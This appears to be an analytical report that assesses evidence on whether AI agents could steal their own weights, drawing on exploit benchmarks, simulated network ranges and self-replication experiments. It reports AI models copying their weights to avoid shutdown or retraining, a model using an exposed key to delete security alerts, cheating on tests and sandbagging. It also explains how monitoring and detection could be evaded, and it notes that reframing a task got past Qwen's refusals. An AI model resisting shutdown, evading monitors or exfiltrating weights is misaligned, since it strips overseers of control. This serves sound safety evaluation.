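A CTF challenge has a solution, and a player who knows this has good reason to keep trying. In a real network, an agent could spend days on a program with no exploitable flaw, so choosing where to look is a large part of the work. When OpenAI set GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, the model found credible leads but never completed a working attack. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more effort. ExploitGym is more realistic in this respect because it doesn't guarantee that each flaw is exploitable, but the agent still starts from a flaw that someone else has found.

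#### No defenders

Nobody watches a typical CTF challenge, so an agent can scan every part of the target, crash it repeatedly and leave obvious traces without lowering its score. ExploitGym's protections are built into the software and make flaws harder to exploit, but no security team investigates crashes or cuts off access. OpenAI tested Astra against a real browser and operating system in a laboratory, where experts were present to supervise the model for safety rather than to stop the attack.

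#### Contamination

A model may have read about a public challenge or its solution during training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in V8. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on the new test and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original. The newer flaws could also be harder, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop.

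A flaw that a model memorized in training could still help it steal weights if the company had not fixed that flaw. AI companies use a lot of common software, and some of it may be out of date. Memorized flaws would help much less against unpublished software that a company wrote for itself, which may include the systems that control access to the weights. A contaminated score is therefore fair evidence about attacks on outdated common software but poor evidence about attacks on private systems.

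#### No large data transfer

A 40-character flag takes up 40 bytes, and a terabyte of weights is 25 billion times larger. An agent can read a flag on its screen and submit it as text, so a model could solve every challenge in OpenAI's set without transferring much data.

### Free retries and the chance of being caught

Pass@12 measures how likely a model is to succeed at least once in 12 attempts, with no penalty for failed attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so its pass@12 is about 72%.

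Now suppose that defenders are watching, and that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of ending the attack. The agent succeeds at once 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases it fails, and half of those failures leave it free to try again from the same position. If *S* is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then:

*S* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *S*

*S* = 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

The chance of success falls from 72% to about 18%, even though the agent can now keep trying until it is detected. If weaker defenders stopped the attack after only 10% of failures, the chance would be about 53%. The 18% and 53% figures assume that the agent learns nothing from its failures and that nobody notices a successful attempt in time to undo it.

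The same calculation does not work for every pass@12 score of 72%, and the score alone is not enough to determine whether it applies. A model could also reach 72% by solving 72% of the challenges on every attempt and never solving the rest. Detection of failed attempts would not lower that model's success rate.

The UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that real models fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's system card for the model reports a 66.7% success rate on a single attempt at the expert tasks, slightly below the average Digital Watch reports, and a 90.5% rate of at least one success in five attempts. If every attempt at every task had a 66.7% chance of success, five attempts would have produced at least one success on 99.6% of the tasks. A few tasks therefore seem to have been very hard for GPT-5.5 even with repeated attempts, though the margin of error (about 13 points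 either way) is too wide to be sure.

Pass@1 is therefore the more useful figure for an attack on a defended company. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time on CVE-Bench. A model with that success rate would eventually succeed in about 95% of attacks if defenders stopped it after half of its failed attempts and it could retry after the others. However, CVE-Bench's flaws are fairly easy to exploit, and a model that exploits them reliably may be much less reliable on harder targets.

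Even a single scored attempt may contain many tries. In ExploitGym, the agent can reset a damaged target to a clean state, and some exploits that got past standard protections relied partly on repeated guessing. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* reports that models able to work for longer can attack by brute force, trying one possibility after another. It also quotes the view that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That is plausible for crude guessing against a monitored system, but less reassuring if the agent can practise on its own copy of the software and attack the real target only once its exploit works.

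### Whether exploit skill removes the hardest barrier

All these differences suggest that test scores overstate a model's ability to steal its weights. However, finding and exploiting unknown flaws may be the hardest part of the theft, in which case a model with that skill has already overcome the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks in general. Finding flaws and developing exploits can take experts months, which has largely limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If AI makes this work much easier, many more attackers could do it. Rodriguez and colleagues don't discuss weights, but their argument also applies to stealing weights through software flaws, because a company that prepares for criminals rather than states is partly relying on few criminals having such skills.

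OpenAI's tests of Astra are better evidence for this argument than any CTF score. The company gave the model a well-protected browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, along with their source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised the work but could not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser, but the experts found that the version of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the kernel test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the system within 12 hours. The flaws were previously unknown, so the model could not have remembered them, and nobody had told it where to look.

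Another OpenAI test, Sandbox Bench, more closely resembles weight theft. It contains 22 challenges built around the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally: runtimes that execute code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Astra's successes included four of the five runtimes, which could help an agent escape a sandbox, and one of the three proxies, which could help it get data out of the company.

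OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs. The runtimes sit inside containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate whatever runs inside them), so an agent that broke out of a runtime would still face the next layer. The score of 10 out of 22 is a share of targets, not the chance of escaping from OpenAI's systems. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

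The argument therefore weakens the claim that a model cannot steal its weights because it cannot break through software. The developer of a model like Astra can no longer assume that an unknown flaw is too hard to find, and would have to show that its other layers of protection hold when one fails. But the argument does not establish that the model could complete the theft, because the next hardest stage could still stop it. That stage may be avoiding detection, where Astra still failed about half the time on Irregular's challenges, or getting terabytes past limits on outgoing data, which none of these tests measured.

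## Evidence from simulated network intrusions

A model that can exploit single flaws may still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion, so evaluators test this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. By the summer of 2026, several models had taken over a small simulated company network from start to finish without human help. A developer can therefore no longer assume that an agent would lose track of the attack before reaching the weights. But nobody was defending that network, and nothing on it was guarded as closely as an AI company guards its weights.

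### The Last Ones

Much of the published evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections partly closed off from one another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside, and its goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program to get there. A simple harness gives the model a standard set of hacking tools. A run can produce far more text than the model can take in at once, so the harness condenses the record of earlier work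 during the run.

AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and usually stops a run after 100 million tokens. It reports the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed all 32. The number of complete runs is the better measure of whether a model could carry out a theft, because an agent that stops at step 31 has not achieved its goal. Step counts are useful for comparing models that rarely or never finish.

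In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs by any model. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table's last column gives the range of true success rates statistically compatible with each result.

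| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | Not given | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–26% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the range, and that the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

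Kimi K3's single success shows that the ability to finish such a range had spread beyond the few most closely guarded models within about three months of the first success. Theft is irrelevant for Kimi K3 itself, because Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's weights within days of the test.

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, although AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly attempted the industrial part. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes those runs because agents in some of them attacked real people and organisations, but it gives no scores.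 Scores would be hard to interpret because faulty instructions led the agent in a number of runs to believe that no permitted solution existed.

### What ten runs can establish

One success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can complete a range, but ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate reliably.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If the true rate were about 7%, it would have had a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. If it were about 65%, it would have had a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. The same result could therefore come from a model that rarely completes the attack or from one that usually does.

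Opus 4.6 finished the range in 0 of 10 attempts, but that result alone does not rule out a fairly high success rate either. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. The average of 16 steps is more informative because it shows that the model typically stopped halfway.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, and the older version in 3 of 10. If those nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, one version would lead by at least three about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence for calling the newer version stronger, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

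A developer that wants to rule out a capability needs far more runs. Even if every run failed, it would take 59 runs to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 299 such runs would cost only about $25,000.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on one network, not differences between networks. More runs would not fix this, because an estimate of how often a model could take over company networks in general would still rest on a sample of one or two networks.

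The limit on tokens can also hide a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, so its score is a lower bound. AISI also found that the computing an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that would take a person an hour, and billions on work that would take weeks. If stealing a well-defended company's weights would take an expert several weeks, a test that stops at 100 million tokens could end long before a capable agent had finished.

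Testers also start each run from a clean copy of the network. In a real company, one agent's failed attempt might leave behind a stolen password or a way in that another agent could use later. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. The success rate of fresh, separate runs would underestimate the risk from agents that can build on each other's work.

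### OpenAI's Cyber Range

OpenAI's Cyber Range test is a set of separate scenarios in a simulated network. It had 15 scenarios when OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Each gives the model an abstract goal, and the model must make a plan, find weaknesses of the kind that real networks have, and combine them. Some scenarios are short, such as using a valid account to move to a second machine and gaining greater privileges there. Others require the model to get past a firewall or keep control of a remote machine over an unreliable connection.

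A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex. This rule, like the one used to score OpenAI's CTF challenges, is suited to detecting a skill, not to measuring reliability. A model that completes a scenario in 10% of trials has an 81% chance of passing it. A model that fails all 16 trials could still have a true success rate of up to 17%.

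Part of the rise from 8 to 12 may therefore be luck. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, but the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed two of those five. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed one scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, though that earlier pass may not have been genuine, because OpenAI has since fixed an unintended flaw in the scenario.

The other three gains are more convincing. In one of them, the agent had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, figure out how it worked and then attack the server. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI gave them technical details the attack required, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without them. An agent looking for its weights would face a similar problem.

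OpenAI lists two main limits of the test. The simulated networks have no defences or monitoring that could disrupt a model once someone discovers it. They also contain less clutter than a network that has been in use for years, so the best route is easier to find.

One scenario includes a partial defence. The agent has to learn the network's detection rules and use them to avoid setting off alerts. If it triggers too many at once, the system temporarily locks it out. GPT-5.3-Codex never passed this scenario fairly. In its first attempts, it gained the privileges it needed but set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and collected the flag. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar approaches without success.

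Models sometimes cheat on these tests, so counting every success would overstate the skill the tests are meant to measure. AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of the task, and warns that a model can appear to have a skill when it has really exploited the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating rates in AISI's cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

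Such behaviour still provides some evidence about weight theft, though. A real company doesn't intend to leave a thief any route to its weights, so a thief would have to exploit mistakes that nobody knew about. An agent that finds an exposed key in a test network, and sees that it can use the key to erase its traces, has shown a skill that would also be useful for stealing weights from a company. The successful attempt is weak evidence only because an AI company may not have made a similar mistake.

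### Whether skill tests predict range results

Range tests are expensive to build and narrow tests are plentiful, but scores on narrow tests only roughly predict how models do on ranges.

GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case. It was about level with GPT-5.2-Codex on professional CTFs and CVE-Bench, but it passed four more Cyber Range scenarios and became the first model to pass all of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. The range results do not fully explain that change of status, because OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. Still, the CTF scores did not reflect the improvement on the range. Irregular's tests of the two models on isolated challenges reflected it slightly better, since the score for simulated network attacks rose from 68% to 86%, although the scores for exploiting flaws and evading detection barely changed.

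Irregular also tests longer attacks, in which the model has to plan several stages, choose between branches and recover from its own errors. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to combine those tasks in sequence. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's scenarios, despite passing 80% of OpenAI's, which also test multi-stage attacks. A model that passes one range may therefore fail another.

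Later models have done much better. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 27% success rate and Astra 59%. Astra solved all but one of the ten scenarios at least once. The two models' scores had been much closer on Irregular's isolated challenges. A skill test can't show much further improvement once scores are near the maximum, but a longer attack still can.

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at another. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole attack 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it completes the attack 72% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. In real attacks, steps differ in difficulty and models tend to get stuck at particular ones,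 but the effect remains.

In AISI's tests, models also succeeded more reliably on narrow tasks than on The Last Ones, a simulated network intrusion. In May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 runs and the newer Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10.

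Open-weight models also do worse on ranges than their scores on narrow tasks suggest. AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. It also notes that a run may stall because the model lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

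Those explanations have different implications for weight theft. If a model stalls because it lacks one skill, it might finish once a person supplies the missing tool or an update adds the skill. If it stalls because it cannot keep track of a long plan, help with a single step would be of little use.

A model can also do better on a range than skill tests suggest. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 nevertheless completed The Last Ones once. Like many real company networks, that range contains weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without being able to break into a modern browser engine, so poor exploit scores do not prove that a model cannot move through a network.

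### How a range differs from an AI company

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A leading AI company differs from The Last Ones in several ways, most of which would make weight theft harder.

The most basic difference is that the designers of a range make sure there is a way to win. AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path. A score of 6 in 10 is therefore an estimate of how often the model finds and follows a route when one exists. An AI company may have no route that an agent could use, or several that nobody has noticed, and the score doesn't show how likely either is.

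A developer of leading models runs far more than 20 machines, and its network could be either harder or easier to attack than a tidy range of that size. An agent would have much more to search through and many more ways to waste its effort, but a large network also has more forgotten accounts, outdated software and spare copies of important files that could help it.

An ordinary victim sees only the traces that an intruder leaves on its network, but an AI developer can also read its agent's plans, provided that the agent writes them down and is working through the monitored harness. OpenAI says that it prepared for Astra by monitoring everything that agents do internally, including their chains of thought, which are the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Setting off an alarm in the range has no consequences for the agent, and even a range with a skilled security team would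 not test an agent against this kind of monitoring.

The Last Ones has four subnets and a protected database, a reasonable imitation of an ordinary business. An AI company at RAND's SL3 would also separate its machines more strictly, keeping its weights on dedicated ones. OpenAI says it strengthened the isolation of its systems for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

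The Last Ones resembles weight theft more closely than a CTF challenge does, because the agent has to extract data from a database rather than just read a short flag. But the agent can succeed without getting terabytes of data past a limit on outgoing traffic.

The starting position is the only aspect of the range that may make the task too hard. An agent in The Last Ones has to discover how the network is arranged and steal the credentials it needs. A research agent inside an AI company may already know the network and have working accounts, so it could skip some of the stages at which models fail in the range. The scores overstate such an agent's chances against monitoring and protected storage, but they may understate how quickly it could find its way around the network.

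### Ranges with defenders, and tests on real systems

The most useful range for this question would copy an AI developer's network and have people or automated systems defending it. None of the ranges with published results described here does both. OpenAI's lockout scenario has an automated defence, but nobody investigates the alarms or changes tactics in response. Irregular's scenarios make attacks longer and more complicated but don't add defenders. Other benchmarks may come closer, and *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building ranges at scale, cites several more, including AgentCyberRange and PACEbench.

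The people who build these tests agree that the lack of active defenders is a gap. RAND argues that evaluations of cyber-offense should include them. In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response, and in May it said work on active defences was under way. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts AISI had listed on its blog by October 2026 reports results from such a range.

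On a defended range, a mistake could end the run. Two models that both complete The Last Ones in 6 of 10 undefended runs could then get very different results if one moves quietly and the other scans everything it can reach. The weak scores for evading detection on Irregular's challenges suggest that many successful runs would fail against defenders, but the undefended results don't show how many.

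Tests on real systems avoid the problem of imitation. AISI has tried two on its own research platform. In one, its engineers used leading models to look for faulty settings in the platform. In the other, they ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox there to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Although AISI had taken steps to prevent this, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It therefore completed part of the first stage of a theft, learning about the organisation around it, without leaving its sandbox or breaking into anything.

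## Evidence from tests of copying weights and self-replication

In a few tests, an agent has to copy a model's weights to another machine and start the copy there. These tests are closer to weight theft than hacking puzzles or cyber ranges are, and by early 2026 one leading model succeeded in most of its attempts. But in the best-documented tests the weights were unguarded, and the closed models that took part, Claude and GPT, copied another model's weights instead of their own.

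### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. As far as its researchers know, theirs was the first test in which a model hacked a machine and then copied itself onto it. They divided a server into two containers, isolated environments that behave much like separate computers. The host container ran the agent and stored a set of weights. The target container ran a website with a security flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the target, find login details there and use them to install a working copy of the model and its harness. A trial succeeded if the copy answered requests.

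Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights, which anyone can download. Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on company servers, so Palisade had them copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (about 119 gigabytes) instead. The 81% success rate reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it installed a Qwen model on a second machine.

| Model | Trials without a refusal | Took control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Working copy |
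|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 trials (33%), while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. All these figures exclude trials in which the model refused, which makes sense in a test of ability. Counting refusals as failures would lower the rate to 72% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15% for GPT-5.4.

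The tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B doesn't show that they are equally capable, because GPT-5.4 had to install the larger Qwen model and used a different harness. The samples are also small, and 12 successes in 36 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 20% to 50%.

For the Claude models, all the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target in every trial but usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but rarely got the copy to answer. Judging these two models by their hacking alone would have led to badly overestimating their ability to replicate. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, reliably transferred the weights and got the copy to answer, which is good evidence that a leading model can complete the last stages of a theft when nobody interferes.

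The experiment is much weaker evidence about the earlier stages, because the agent already had the weights on the machine where it ran its commands and had to break into only the machine that received them. AI companies normally keep weights off machines where agents run commands, so a thief inside a company would have to break into the machines that hold the weights or find a copy somewhere less secure. The target was also easy to hack. The prompt included its address, and each website had one simple flaw and no further defences, and stored login details that real websites rarely expose in this way.

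It matters less that Claude copied Qwen's weights instead of its own, because files of the same size are equally hard to move. But a leading model's weights may be many times larger than 119 gigabytes. Palisade's agents also ran the Qwen copies with publicly available software, while a closed model may need its developer's private software to run. A thief might have to steal that software too, or write a replacement.

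In some trials, the agent worked out that the weights were available on Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, and fetched them from there instead of moving them from the host. Palisade had not suggested this and saw it most often with Opus 4.6, so that model probably moved the weights from the host in fewer than 81% of trials. This method would not work for weights that a company has never published.

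Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies over the public internet. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It hacked a machine in the United States and started a copy there, which hacked a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland hacked one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and each target website had a different kind of flaw. But the researchers had arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name. Outside the test, an agent would have to find badly secured servers with the right chips, and Palisade thinks this search would probably be the main bottleneck.

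One objection from outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* is that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Palisade partly answers this in its paper by noting that AI infrastructure routinely carries large model files and that its agents used several transfer methods, so defenders can't look for a single pattern. Each copy also took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

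The objection is stronger than the answer in the case of weight theft. Model files often move between a developer's own machines, but they rarely have a reason to leave the company, and a limit on outgoing data applies to files that leave.

Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it would need. Palisade accepts that leading models may need much more hardware than its Qwen copies, which ran on one or two chips. This need for hardware makes it harder for an agent to find somewhere to run its weights, but it does not protect the weights from theft. A stolen file could be stored until hardware became available, or an accomplice could supply the hardware.

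### The claims of Pan and colleagues

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported self-replication well before Palisade, in tests that involved no hacking. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they told two open-weight models to start a running copy of themselves on the local device. Each model's weights were unprotected in the folder where the agent started work. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. One trial failed because the agent, responding to a suspected technical conflict, shut down the server that was running its own model.

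The next year, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems built on open-weight models. This time the agent had to request a second container and transfer its weights and harness there. The weights were again the model's own and were stored unprotected in its project folder, and the prompt supplied the credentials for requesting the container. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and two succeeded in seven of the ten.

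Pan and colleagues also made the destination harder for one model to use by removing software, occupying the network ports it needed or leaving too little disk space. The model got around all three problems, in some cases by deleting existing files. This is evidence that it persists through technical problems, but a security control is a different kind of obstacle because someone designed it to keep intruders out and may respond when it fails.

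Pan and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their stronger models could complete only a few replication steps. The challenge is fair as far as elicitation goes, because weaker models succeeded with a general-purpose harness that made them plan three steps ahead. The companies' tests may therefore have understated what their models could do.

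But the Fudan tests also made replication easier, because the agent had its weights, credentials and destination from the start. Palisade makes a similar criticism, that the agent already had access to the target. *SOCK*, the replication benchmark, objects that such experiments often ignore whether a copy can persist and give too little weight to the cost of computing.

The success rates of different replication tests can't be compared directly. An open model from 2024 scored 90% in Pan and colleagues' first test, while Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model, scored 6% in Palisade's. These scores mostly reflect how much work each test left to the agent, so a claim that a model replicates "90% of the time" means almost nothing without a description of the setup.

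### SOCK

*SOCK* has five tasks, none of which involves weights. In two of them, the agent copies its own code, at most to a neighbouring container. The other three require it to start a new process, keep a hidden process running in the background, and schedule a program to restart at intervals. The code is unprotected, and the agent is instructed to perform each task.

The containers are too small for a realistic weight transfer. By default, each has about a gigabyte of disk space and a network allowance of about 10 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is roughly 100,000 times that allowance. Seven of the eight models tested were also closed, so their weights stayed on their developers' servers and the agent copied at most its own harness code.

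Each model had one attempt at each of the five tasks, and together they passed 26 of 40 (65%). The benchmark's overall score is harder to interpret because the rankings don't match the number of tasks passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite also passing all five.

*SOCK* attributes such results to a formula that rewards speed and low use of resources, in which one very poor task score can substantially lower the total. That does not explain the tie at 52.76, because a formula that includes elapsed time would be very unlikely to give two models that passed different numbers of tasks the same score to two decimal places. The pass counts are more reliable than the scores, but they measure skills that are ordinary for any agent that manages software.

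### AISI's replication tasks

AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the parts of replication separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and keeping a copy running there. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

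In RepliBench, the strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power. These tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The models struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they had obtained and to keep access to them.

Palisade's results for models of that period are consistent with AISI's, since Opus 4 could take over a machine but rarely got a copy running on it. Opus 4.6 has overcome at least the first of these weaknesses on easy targets, so AISI's account of where models are weak is probably out of date.

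Only one of the four groups of tasks concerns obtaining weights, so the average can rise even if models get no better at stealing them. AISI's report does not specify whose weights those tasks used, where they were stored or what guarded them. AISI described all the tests as simplified versions of real actions and judged that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to without being prompted. As with any set of separate stage scores, a model can pass every stage and still fail to combine them. The tests are also simplified, so a model may pass the easy version of a step and fail the real one.

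### Whether models copy weights without instructions

The tests so far mostly measure ability, because the researchers told the models what to do. Pan and colleagues report one exception, which they call self-exfiltration without explicit instruction. A model read a file announcing that an upgrade would permanently shut down its system, then copied itself to another server. But its instructions were to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade. Copying itself was a reasonable way to follow those instructions, so the trial is weak evidence that the model would have done this unprompted.

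Other researchers have built scenarios specifically to test willingness. The evaluation group Apollo Research ran the 2024 test, described earlier, in which OpenAI's o1 tried to copy its supposed weights in 2% of cases. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reports that o1 never tried this without a prompt urging it to pursue its goal strongly. The planted memos and this prompt together produced the attempts.

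A different experiment from the same year produced much higher rates. Greenblatt and colleagues, cited in Palisade's paper, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

Anthropic ran similar scenarios with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that in a few instances the model took "(fictional) opportunities" to copy its weights to outside servers. This generally happened when the model faced extremely harmful retraining and could send the weights to an outside service run by humans. In one case, according to Willison, the model had seen evidence of a plan to retrain it for military use by the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The Decoder describes another scenario, in which the model believed it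 was already running on an outside machine and made backups of itself. This is weaker evidence of willingness to escape than if the model had started the escape itself.

Fortune (2025) called the tests of Opus 4 fictional and highly contrived. For that reason, the results can't be used to predict how often the model would attempt theft in normal use. They still show that a model can choose to copy its weights when the situation gives it a strong enough reason, including a moral one. Developers cannot assume that such a situation will never arise by accident.

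Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Palisade also cites, used less dramatic pressure. They gave models access to a cluster of servers and put them under operational strain, and more than half attempted to replicate. Making extra copies on servers that an agent already manages is closer to a rogue internal deployment than to weight theft, but the finding suggests that a model may copy itself simply because more copies would help with its work.

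Anthropic (2026) ran such scenarios on models from six companies in summer 2026, and describes the results as behaviours that appear when researchers actively look for misalignment. A search of that kind can find examples but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. AISI reviewed more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found a few cases in which the model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. A model that recognises a staged escape route could likewise behave better or worse than it would with a real one.

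Palisade's tests also provide recent evidence on whether a model will carry out a theft that someone else has asked for. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 trials and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and Palisade could get around their refusals by presenting the task as a hacking puzzle or a safety test. Refusals therefore offer limited protection against a person who instructs a model to exfiltrate itself.

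### Why a file within reach is not a test of security

The chance that an agent steals its weights in a given situation is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. When a test places supposed weights where the agent can copy them, success is nearly certain for almost any agent that can use a command line. The observed rate of copying therefore reflects how often the model chooses to copy the weights and doesn't measure its hacking ability.

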